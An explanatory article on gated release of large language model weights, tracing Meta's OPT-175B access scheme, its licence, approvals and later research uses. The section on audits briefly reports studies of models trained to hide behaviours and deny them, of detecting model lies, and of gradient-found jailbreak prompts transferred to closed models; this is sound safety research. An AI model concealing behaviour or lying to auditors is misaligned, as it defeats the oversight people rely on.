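# Releasing large model weights to approved researchers, from OPT-175B to LLaMA

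## Model weights and the ways developers share them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts gradually until the predictions improve. The code that uses the weights is fairly short and often public, but the weights themselves are expensive to produce. Because they are only numbers in a file, anyone who has the file can run, change or copy the model.

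Developers therefore have to decide who gets the file. Some keep it on their own computers and let people send requests and receive outputs through an application programming interface, or API. Others make an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights, though the license may still limit how they use them. In a gated release, people apply for access, and only those the developer approves can download the weights. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, chose a gated release in May 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. It did so again in February 2023 for LLaMA, whose weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

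### What a copy of the weights allows

A person using an API sends text to a model and gets text back, sometimes with the probability the model assigned to each word. Bucknall and Trager (2023) call this sampling in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, and list it alongside three things researchers do to a model directly: fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them.

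Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they set the terms and choose the method. Someone with the weights can train on any data and change the formula that scores the model's errors. Inspecting means reading the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. It also includes reading gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower a chosen score. Modifying means changing the activations while the model runs. For example, a researcher might set one component's activations to zero to see what the model can no longer do.

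Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and recorded how each team had accessed its models. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, none relied on an API alone: 14 used models built by the team's own organization, nine used downloadable models and two used a mix. Testing a model's behaviour required less access, and five of the 15 papers that did so used only an API. University researchers rarely have a large model of their own, so 10 of their 18 papers used downloadable ones. Seven of 12 researchers interviewed said that access had determined which projects they took on.

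*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who host a model locally can also keep the same version for as long as they keep the file, whereas a developer can update or retire the model behind an API in the middle of a study. Local hosting keeps sensitive data private, the paper adds, and makes it hard for anyone to monitor what the user does. This privacy gives a hospital a reason to want the weights, but the difficulty of monitoring may lead a developer worried about misuse to withhold them. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can no longer monitor a downloaded copy, enforce rate limits, cut off a user or update the safeguards.

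A developer can share a model's weights without disclosing other information researchers want, such as what data the model was trained on. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained about such missing information at least as much as about missing weights.

### Whether audits need more than an API

The best-known argument for deeper access concerns audits, in which outsiders run structured tests to look for risks in a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs only) from white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning). Its argument starts from the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to test in full. A black-box auditor who happens to find a failure can show that it exists, but finding no failures is only weak evidence that the model has none.

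An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which change to a prompt pushes the model hardest toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by running that calculation on an openly available model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring it back, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can test for such abilities.

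Casper and colleagues also give an example about sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Reading sampled conversations can at best show that those samples contain no bad examples. It would be much stronger evidence against such adaptation if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. This example is a best case, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

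Auditors do not need to download the weights to do any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the parameters. In their comparison, that restriction is the only difference from full white-box access. The need for deep access therefore does not by itself justify downloads, though they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure.

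There is also a case for API access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results of such audits reflect how the system would behave in practice. More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of access to a model's internals depends heavily on the task.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many openings for the target to continue as raw text. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%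 on one group of models, made almost no difference on another, and in one case lowered it. These results partly reflect the agent's limitations, since it often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied. The experiment also required access to the weights, because the 56 versions could not have been trained through a chat interface.

The newest work, published on 25 November 2026, tries to quantify the value of access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access, query limit and size. Extra access barely helped auditors measure whether a classifier favoured one group over another, because the outputs already contain the information needed. When the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to a different input, success depended on access. Auditors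 given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors with different levels of access could detect lies in four large language models, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the activations scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and a single layer of activations scored 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. On kinds of lies absent from the auditor's training, even full access and the most data gave an average of only 0.67, and for some kinds more access lowered the score. These results make it hard to defend either requiring full white-box access for every audit or always refusing it.

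Outside evaluators still get little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often limit evaluators to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks to do their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

### How much memory the weights take

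Someone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI computation. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in 16 bits (2 bytes), so a model's size in gigabytes is twice its number of parameters in billions. Running the model takes about a fifth more memory than that, according to a rule of thumb from Solaiman and colleagues. The table applies this rule to three of Meta's models.

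| Model | Bits per weight | Weights alone | With a fifth added | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 16 | 350 GB | 420 GB | Six data-centre GPUs of 80 GB each |
| LLaMA-65B | 16 | 130 GB | 156 GB | Two such GPUs, with almost nothing to spare |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 14 GB | 17 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| LLaMA-7B | 4 | 3.5 GB | 4.2 GB | An ordinary laptop |

The last row shows quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and usually lowers quality somewhat. It would reduce OPT-175B to about 88 GB, still too much for a single 80 GB processor. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of such a processor at roughly $25,000, so the six in the first row would cost about $150,000, excluding the server that holds them.

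Fine-tuning every weight takes even more memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model, Solaiman and colleagues put the weights at 810 GB and full fine-tuning at 3.25 terabytes, about four times as much. The same ratio gives 1.4 terabytes for OPT-175B. Methods that train only a small set of added weights avoid most of this. Still, hardware is a second barrier to using a model of OPT-175B's size, one that most university groups cannot overcome without help, though it is hardly a barrier for LLaMA-7B.

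### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second is staged release, in which the developer releases a model in steps and studies the effects between them. The next three are hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, and downloadable weights. At the sixth, everything is public, including the training data and code. Solaiman's examples of full openness include BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in an open collaboration.

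Gating is a separate choice from a model's position on this line. A developer can combine it with a website, an API or a download, but not with a fully open release. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads, though still a barrier. Staged release also fits the line a little awkwardly, because it is a timetable, and each stage needs its own form of access.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for a middle course between withholding a model and releasing it openly. He observes that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It combines controls on use (who may use the model and for what) with controls on modification and copying, which prevent users from removing the controls on use.

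One objection to sharing only part of the information needed to run a model is that any amount is either too little or too much. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a fully working model, while the rest couldn't generate text. With an API, by contrast, the developer can allow some uses and forbid others, monitor what happens and change the rules later.

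An obvious objection is that this leaves the power with the developer. Shevlane replies that open release does not give the public that power either, because each user can use the model as they like but has no say over what others do with it. He would have governments or independent bodies set the rules. His point about open release is fair, but it only weakly answers the objection while no such body exists and the company decides alone.

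### GPT-2 and GPT-3

By early 2022, developers had tried two of these approaches, and OpenAI had tried both. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before the full release, it shared the largest model with four research institutions, an arrangement similar to a small gated release but with partners instead of applicants. A group at one of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, examined how extremists might use the model. OpenAI also published its noncommercial legal agreement for this sharing so that other organizations could copy the scheme.

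Researchers learned some things during the delay. The Middlebury group showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to release the full model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is harder to say how much misuse the delay prevented, because by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

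OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and opened an API to it in June 2020. It explained that selling access would pay for its research and that few organizations besides large companies could run such models anyway. VentureBeat also quoted OpenAI's reasoning that a developer can adjust access to an API if harmful uses appear, unlike access to an open-source model. The one exception to the API was a license, announced that September, for Microsoft to use GPT-3 in its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

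Researchers learned a good deal about GPT-3 through the API, including how truthful its answers were and what biases it had, and OpenAI later added fine-tuning. But they worked on copies in OpenAI's possession, as Shevlane put it in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, and many of the other most capable models were not available in any form. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly toward the open end of Solaiman's line. In early 2022, outsiders could generally examine the internals of small models but not of large ones, though they could query some large models.

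### How a gated release works

In a gated release, a developer shares model weights only with applicants it approves. Applicants usually begin by filling out a web form about who they are, where they work and what they want the model for. The developer's staff then screen the answers. They may look for a university address or a record of publications, and they turn down anyone outside the groups they mean to serve.

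Applicants also have to accept a license. For a research release, this is typically a noncommercial research license, which limits use of the weights to research and forbids passing them on.

An approved applicant receives a signed link, which is a download address containing an expiry date and a code that the developer's storage service computes with a secret key. When someone opens the link, the service checks the code and refuses the request if anyone has altered the address or the date has passed. The developer can also disable the link before it expires.

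The approved researcher then downloads the weights. At one gigabit per second, this takes about 47 minutes for the 350 GB of OPT-175B and about two minutes for the 14 GB of LLaMA-7B. Disabling the link afterward doesn't affect the copy on the researcher's disk, so the developer has only the license to control what the researcher does with it.

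## OPT-175B: Meta's release to approved researchers in 2022

Meta's research division, Meta AI, announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. OPT stands for Open Pre-trained Transformer, and a transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), it was the first language system of its size to come with both the trained model and the code needed to train and use it.

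### What Meta released

Researchers had to apply only for the largest model. Meta let anyone download seven smaller versions, which had between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* reported that a version with 66 billion followed in June. People can still download it from Meta AI's *OPT* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Meta had trained the whole set on the same data with similar settings so that researchers could study the effect of size alone.

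The training data contained about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, news, web pages, Wikipedia and a large collection of Reddit conversations. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the release, described these sources in detail, but Meta did not distribute the combined dataset. Anyone who wanted it had to collect the parts, which were public, and repeat the filtering.

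Meta also published its training code, metaseq, and the logbook its engineers kept during training. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, puts the logbook at 114 pages and dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The run used 992 Nvidia A100 processors, and machines failed repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts, estimated more than 70 automatic ones, and reported replacing over 100 machines in two months. Lockwood calculates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time.

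Some of the trouble was mathematical. The model's prediction errors sometimes rose sharply, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller changes to the weights at each step. They once switched to a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Developers generally leave such details out of their papers, so the logbook was useful to anyone planning a similar run, and anyone could read it without Meta's approval.

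Meta's release was nearly the reverse of Shevlane's structured access, since Meta published much of the information needed to rebuild the model but restricted access to the model itself. Very few readers of the logbook could have rebuilt the model, because 992 processors at roughly $25,000 each would cost about $25 million.

### How the model compared with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tried to replicate GPT-3 by copying its size and most of its design. They then tested both families of models on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story or answering school science questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Both families gave erratic results on the other three, probably because the tests were small (one had only 56 questions).

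The paper is less clear about the results when the prompt did include examples. Its text describes the two families' average scores as similar, but the chart's caption describes OPT as lagging behind GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set up some of the tests differently. For one reading-comprehension task, they queried GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and could not reproduce OpenAI's published score.

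OPT-175B was also harder to use than a modern chatbot. When given a direct instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It repeated itself, sometimes getting stuck in a loop, and it made factual errors. OpenAI had already described InstructGPT, a way of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that similar training might help OPT. Approved researchers in 2022 could therefore download a model close to the GPT-3 of 2020, which had not had this training.

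### Toxicity and bias

Zhang and colleagues also compared OPT-175B with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model on OpenAI's API, on several tests of social harm. The table gives the main scores.

| Test | Better score | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, no examples in the prompt | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, a few examples, yes or no | Higher | 0.354 | 0.759 |
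| Detecting hate speech, a few examples, three possible answers | Higher | 0.672 | 0.812 |
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotyped sentences | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes | Lower | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| StereoSet, combined with language ability | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |

In the hate speech test, the model had to judge whether a statement was racist or sexist. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. OPT-175B scored higher than GPT-3 in every version of the test, in one case by a very large margin. Zhang and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Their model had been trained on a great deal of unmoderated social media, and OpenAI's API may have added safety controls that interfered with GPT-3's answers. They couldn't determine the cause because they couldn't see how the API worked internally.

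CrowS-Pairs presents two nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. OPT-175B chose the stereotype more often than GPT-3 did in seven of nine categories, equally often on disability and less often on religion. On StereoSet, a similar test, the two models scored almost the same. Together, the tests show that OPT-175B is at most slightly more biased than GPT-3.

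The evidence on toxicity is stronger. Zhang and colleagues had the model continue each of 10,000 opening phrases 25 times and used an automatic scorer to estimate how toxic the continuations were. OPT-175B's were more toxic than those of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On a test of replies to unsafe messages, where 0 is the safest score, OPT-175B scored 0.567, while BlenderBot 1, a Meta chatbot fine-tuned on curated conversations, scored 0.250. Zhang and colleagues described prompts that provoke harmful output as "trivial to find". They knew of methods for reducing the problem but did not use them because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3.

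### Why Meta restricted the largest model

Given those results, Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They said they restricted OPT-175B to researchers under a noncommercial license because they wanted the limitations of large models measured before companies built products on them. Meta AI also said in its announcement that the license was meant to prevent misuse.

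Meta also shared the weights so that other groups would not have to train such a model again. It estimated that the training run emitted 75 tons of carbon, against an outside estimate of 500 for GPT-3, though its figure roughly doubled once it included trial runs, the smaller models and downtime. Avoiding repeated training is a good reason to let people download the model, but it applies equally to people Meta would have turned down.

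The model's limitations don't fully explain the restriction either, because Meta let anyone download the 66-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same Reddit conversations and also had no added safeguards. The paper's comparisons on toxicity and bias cover only the 175-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the smaller one was safer. Perhaps Meta was more careful with the larger model because it came closest to GPT-3 and was the one a competitor would most want to sell. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they restricted one model and not the other.

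### Who could apply and how Meta chose

Meta AI announced that three groups were eligible: academic researchers; people affiliated with government, civil society or academic organizations; and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. Applicants filled in a request form, and Meta staff checked by hand that the answers were accurate and consistent before sending a download link.

Meta did not treat eligible applicants alike. In Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), a progress report from 26 July, the company explained that it was expanding access gradually and gave high priority to people who did all of the following:

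- linked to their earlier publications;
- used an email address that matched an academic institution or industry research lab;
- described their intended research in extensive detail.

These criteria are sensible for identifying people quickly. Publications and an institutional address are fairly easy to check and hard to fake, and a career researcher would risk their reputation by breaking the license. But meeting the criteria is little evidence that an applicant can keep a 350 GB file secure, and Meta AI did not list security among them.

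The email criterion also fits poorly with the list of eligible groups. People at government agencies or charities could apply, but their work addresses would match neither a university nor an industry lab, so they could not meet all three conditions without a second affiliation. New graduate students could supply the address but often had no publications. Independent researchers were even worse off because they had no institution to vouch for them and might not fall into an eligible group at all. Requiring a detailed plan favoured people who already knew what they wanted to test over those who wanted to explore the model first.

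Meta said it hoped to bring more voices into the debate about large language models, but the people most likely to get access quickly were established researchers at recognized institutions. Even so, this was wider access than outsiders had previously had to the weights of a model this size.

Approved researchers still needed hardware that could run OPT-175B. The model needs 420 GB of memory, and Meta's code could run it on 16 of Nvidia's older V100 processors, which have a combined 512 GB in their 32 GB version. *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would have loved to use the model but said that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure" to run it.

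### What the license allowed

DeepLearning.AI also reported that Meta would not give the model to military researchers or to people working with biometric or surveillance data. The text of Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) is a little different, because it restricts what people do with the model and does not mention their profession. It rules out:

- commercial or production use;
- military purposes and work in the service of nuclear technology;
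- surveillance, including research and development related to it;
- biometric processing, such as identifying people by their faces;
- use that breaks the law or violates other people's rights, including access from countries under a US embargo.

Under these terms, a scientist at a military academy could study the model's biases, but a computer scientist at a civilian university could not use it to develop surveillance tools. Meta may have been stricter when screening applicants. The restrictions also covered the text the model produced, so a company could not use OPT-175B to write training data for a commercial product. Meta kept the same list of forbidden uses in its *LLaMA License Agreement* a year later.

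The license was personal, and researchers could not transfer or sublicense it without Meta's written consent. But it let them "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own noncommercial research, provided they included a copy of the license and a copyright notice with anything they distributed. A researcher might reasonably have read this as permission to share the model with a collaborator, or as permission to share only code. The definition of the licensed software covers programs, algorithms and code, and the agreement never mentions weights or parameters.

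Meta could end the license at any time by giving notice, and any breach ended it automatically. Researchers also had to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if their use of the model, or the results they got from it, led to a claim against the company. The agreement did not require researchers to store the files securely or to delete them once the license ended. It also had no provision for Meta to check what researchers were doing, so the company would have learned of a breach mainly if somebody noticed and reported it.

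The same license covered the smaller models, which people could download without applying. Hugging Face at first labelled the 30-billion-parameter version with the MIT license, which permits commercial use, and corrected the label after a user pointed out the error in *Facebook/opt-30b license*, a thread on its forum. The noncommercial terms for the smaller models depended entirely on users reading and respecting them, whereas applicants for OPT-175B at least had to tell Meta who they were.

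### Requests and approvals by July 2022

By 26 July, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for OPT-175B. Meta AI had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. It did not describe the remaining entities, which numbered almost 290, or 43% of the total. Some presumably belonged to government or civil society, though the published figures don't show how many. If so, the email criterion had not kept those groups out entirely.

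Meta AI did not publish enough information to work out its acceptance rate. The 668 approvals equal about 15% of the 4,500 requests, but Meta was still letting people in gradually, so many of the other applicants were waiting for an answer, and the company did not report how many it had rejected. Requests also came from individuals as well as institutions, while approvals are given as entities, and a single university could have sent several requests. If each approved entity had accounted for three requests on average, about 2,000 of the 4,500 would have succeeded, or 45%.

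Screening had fallen far behind demand. Meta had received an average of about 54 requests a day and approved about eight entities a day. Even allowing for several requests from one institution, a manual process at that speed would leave many people waiting for months. Some may still have been trying a year later. An access request for OPT-175B, posted on 15 June 2023 under *Issues* on metaseq's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was still open in early 2024. This is weak evidence about the whole process, since it is only one request and staff may have answered the applicant elsewhere.

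Meta AI also listed 11 kinds of work that people had proposed, including protein design, quantum physics, proofs in mathematical logic, translation for languages with little training data, and moderation of online platforms. Nearly all of these would use the model as a tool for some other problem. Only a few come close to measuring the limitations of language models, the purpose Zhang and colleagues had given for restricting access, and the one entry that mentions bias is about bias in survey interviews. The list was a selection for a company blog, so it may not represent all the requests, but it suggests that Meta's screening did not limit access to studies of the model's own faults. The studies that researchers later published are a better guide to how they used it.

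### Whether the weights circulated outside the gate

No widely reported leak of OPT-175B followed the release. When LLaMA's weights appeared online in March 2023, ten months after Meta began accepting applications for OPT-175B, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Vice evidently knew of no earlier leak of OPT-175B.

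A copy does seem to have become public, either later or without attracting much attention. An account called Neko-Institute-of-Science posted a folder of files named *OPT-175B-NumPy* on Hugging Face, with the description "Upload OPT 175B NumPy weights" (NumPy is a software library for handling large arrays of numbers). The upload was more than a year old in October 2024, so it dates from October 2023 or earlier. The page showed no application form and had six likes.

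In a short note on the page, *OPT 175B NumPy*, the uploader describes converting the weights on a personal computer, using about 600 GB of hard disk space as a slow substitute for memory. That figure is plausible because the weights take up 350 GB and a conversion may need to hold much of the model twice. The uploader also directs readers to FlexGen, a program for running large models on limited hardware. The note was still online in November 2025.

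The uploader does not explain where the original files came from, and the page includes no confirmation from Meta that they are genuine. An approved researcher may have posted them or passed them to someone who did. Still, the detailed account of the conversion and the folder of weights make it likely that people could get OPT-175B without Meta's approval by late 2023. The uploader included a license file, as Meta required of anyone distributing copies, but posting the model publicly seems inconsistent with a license that was personal and limited to the holder's own research.

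The upload probably attracted so little attention because few people had a use for it. By then LLaMA was circulating too, and its smaller versions were far easier to run. OPT-175B may have gone the first months without leaking partly because it was so difficult to run. If so, the absence of an early leak is weaker evidence that Meta's screening worked than it seems.

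## What researchers did with OPT-175B

Between August 2022 and March 2023, researchers published at least five studies that used the full OPT-175B model. Four of them looked for ways to run large models with fewer computing resources. This addressed a second barrier to using OPT-175B, since few approved groups had enough hardware for it. The fifth, from Stanford University, tested how the model behaved.

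### Rounding the weights to 8 bits

The earliest of the five halved the memory OPT-175B needs, by storing most of its weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, started from a common method called absmax quantization. It finds the number furthest from zero in a set, scales the whole set so that this number becomes 127 or −127, and rounds the rest to whole numbers:

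rounded value = round(127 × value ÷ largest absolute value)

Eight bits are enough to store any whole number from −127 to 127. Dividing by the same scale factor recovers roughly the original value.

The method fails when one number is much larger than the others, because the scale becomes too coarse for the rest. Dettmers and colleagues found that this happens in large language models, where some activations were up to 20 times larger than the others. These outliers appeared in every layer of models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, and ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outliers while processing 2,048 tokens, all in the same six positions, or features, of its lists of activations. Setting the outlier features to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are, by 600% to 1,000%,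 compared with about 0.1% for seven random features.

Since the outliers matter so much and occur in so few places, LLM.int8() treats them separately:

1. It sets aside every feature in which some activation is larger than 6, ignoring the sign.
2. It multiplies those activations by their weights in the usual 16 bits.
3. It rounds the other activations and weights to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, and multiplies them.
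4. It undoes the scaling and adds the two results.

The table shows a small example with four activations, one of them an outlier. The layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products. Only the activations are rounded here, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.02 | |
| Exact activations | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.040 |
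| One scale for all four, rounded | 1 | −3 | 1 | 127 | |
| Converted back | 0.47 | −1.42 | 0.47 | 60 | 0.869 |
| Outlier set aside, others rounded | 53 | −127 | 32 | 60 | |
| Converted back | 0.501 | −1.200 | 0.302 | 60 | 1.038 |

With a single scale, 0.5 and 0.3 become the same whole number and the answer is off by 16%. Handling the outlier separately cuts the error to about 0.2%. In a real model, more than 99.9% of the values still use 8 bits, so handling the outliers separately takes very little extra memory.

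Dettmers and colleagues tested the method on OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using four standard tasks. The 8-bit models matched the accuracy of the 16-bit versions at every size, while the best earlier 8-bit method did no better than random guessing on the largest models. A university server with eight 24 GB gaming cards, previously limited to OPT-66B, could now run OPT-175B.

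However, this study is weak evidence of what the gated release achieved, because Tim Dettmers did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook AI Research and so was not really an outside applicant.

### Fitting the model on one processor

OPT-175B still needed several GPUs at 8 bits per weight. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compressed its weights to 3 or 4 bits each. The name combines OPT with PTQ, short for post-training quantization.

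GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible. Suppose two inputs to a layer nearly always have the same value. If rounding raises the first input's weight by 0.03, lowering the second's by 0.03 leaves the output almost unchanged. To learn which inputs vary together, Frantar and colleagues ran 128 excerpts from random web pages through the model. GPTQ loads only a small part of the model at a time, so it could run on one 80 GB processor, where it took 4.2 hours.

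When GPTQ compressed OPT-175B's weights to 4 bits each, the model's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 8.34 to 8.37 (lower is better). Plain rounding to 4 bits gave 10.54, worse than the uncompressed 13-billion-parameter OPT. At 3 bits, GPTQ gave 8.68, while plain rounding gave about 7,300, making the model useless. The 3-bit GPTQ version took up 63 GB, plus about 9 GB of working memory for a text of the maximum length, so it fitted on one 80 GB GPU instead of five. On 48 GB GPUs, it needed two instead of eight, and the time per token fell from 589 to 130 milliseconds.

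Perplexity is a poor measure of social harm. Meta had restricted access to the model so that researchers could measure its faults. Frantar and colleagues made it much easier to run without checking whether compression had changed those faults, although they recommended a thorough study of its effect on bias.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) instead used pruning, which sets weights to zero so that a computer can skip them. The obvious method, removing the smallest weights, raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000 when half the weights were removed. The paper's method also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each one it removes. With half the weights gone, it gave a perplexity of 8.21, slightly better than the original, although the improvement seemed specific to that dataset. Average accuracy on five other tests barely changed, from 70.3% to 70.5%. Pruning the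 model took about four hours on one processor.

The two methods can also be combined. Keeping half the weights at 4 bits each, plus one bit per weight to record which ones remain, takes an average of 3 bits per weight. The result had a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 for GPTQ alone at the same size.

### Running the model on a 16 GB card

Even when compressed, OPT-175B was too large for the single modest GPU that many researchers had. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) ran a model of OPT-175B's size on one 16 GB card by keeping most of it in the computer's ordinary memory and on its disk. The program loads one layer at a time, applies it to a large batch of prompts and then replaces it with the next. Loading a layer is slow, but each load serves every prompt in the batch.

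With 256 prompts at once, FlexGen produced 0.69 tokens per second, compared with 0.01 for the two existing programs that worked this way. Storing the weights and working memory in 4 bits raised FlexGen's speed to 1.12 tokens per second, but a batch of 144 prompts still took over an hour to return 32 tokens each. This is acceptable for processing documents overnight but too slow for a conversation. The machine also needed 208 GB of ordinary memory and a large, fast disk.

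Together, the studies reduced the hardware requirement considerably within a year:

| Method | Published | Hardware that could run OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | May 2022 | Five 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
| LLM.int8() | August 2022 | Eight 24 GB gaming cards |
| GPTQ at 3 bits | October 2022 | One 80 GB GPU or two 48 GB cards |
| FlexGen | March 2023 | One 16 GB card with 208 GB of ordinary memory, for batches only |

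### Stanford's evaluation

The study closest to Meta's stated purpose was *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a set of standard tests called HELM. The researchers gave 30 models from 12 organizations the same prompts across 42 kinds of task, and measured fairness, robustness and toxicity as well as accuracy. For OPT-175B alone, the tests involved about 851,000 queries and took 3,400 GPU hours, equivalent to 18 days on one of the eight-GPU machines used.

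Liang and colleagues found that OPT-175B could tell whether online comments were toxic only 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had reported that it detected hate speech well, scoring well above GPT-3. The two tests used different data and scoring, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that Zhang and colleagues' result did not carry over to toxic comments in general. Liang and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed right after small changes to a comment, such as added typos. By this measure, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mentioned White people, and from 51.3% to 8.8% on those that mentioned Black people.

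Liang and colleagues found that OPT-175B predicted the text of tweets better than any other model in their study, but it did worse on African American English than on White English. It needed 2.114 bits per byte for African American English, about 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for White English. Every model for which they had such data showed this kind of gap.

They also found that OPT-175B's score could depend heavily on how they posed the question, so a single published accuracy figure for the model means little without the exact prompt. On a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, it scored 79.1% when they had it rate each ending separately, but 30.2% when they gave it five worked examples and then listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam.

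### Which of the applicants' ideas led to results

Meta AI named 11 kinds of work that applicants had proposed by July 2022. Of these, compression has the clearest published results, in GPTQ and SparseGPT. Even these may not match what was proposed, because Meta AI's phrase, "novel algorithms for compression", could equally mean using a language model to compress other data rather than compressing the model itself.

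HELM's results are also relevant to a second proposal on Meta AI's list, the moderation of online platforms. OPT-175B detected toxic comments at chance level, so it is no use as a moderator without further training. HELM also measured bias, but Meta AI's proposal concerned bias in survey interviews, a different subject.

For translation between languages with little training data, the best results came from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. It came out in July 2022, about two months after OPT-175B. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 46 human languages and scoring its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human translation. It scored 29.9 from Bengali to English, while a much smaller dedicated translation model scored 22.9. Between Swahili and Yoruba, both rare in its training data, it scored only 1.3 in one direction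 and 0.9 in the other. OPT-175B was poorly suited to this work because its token vocabulary was built for English.

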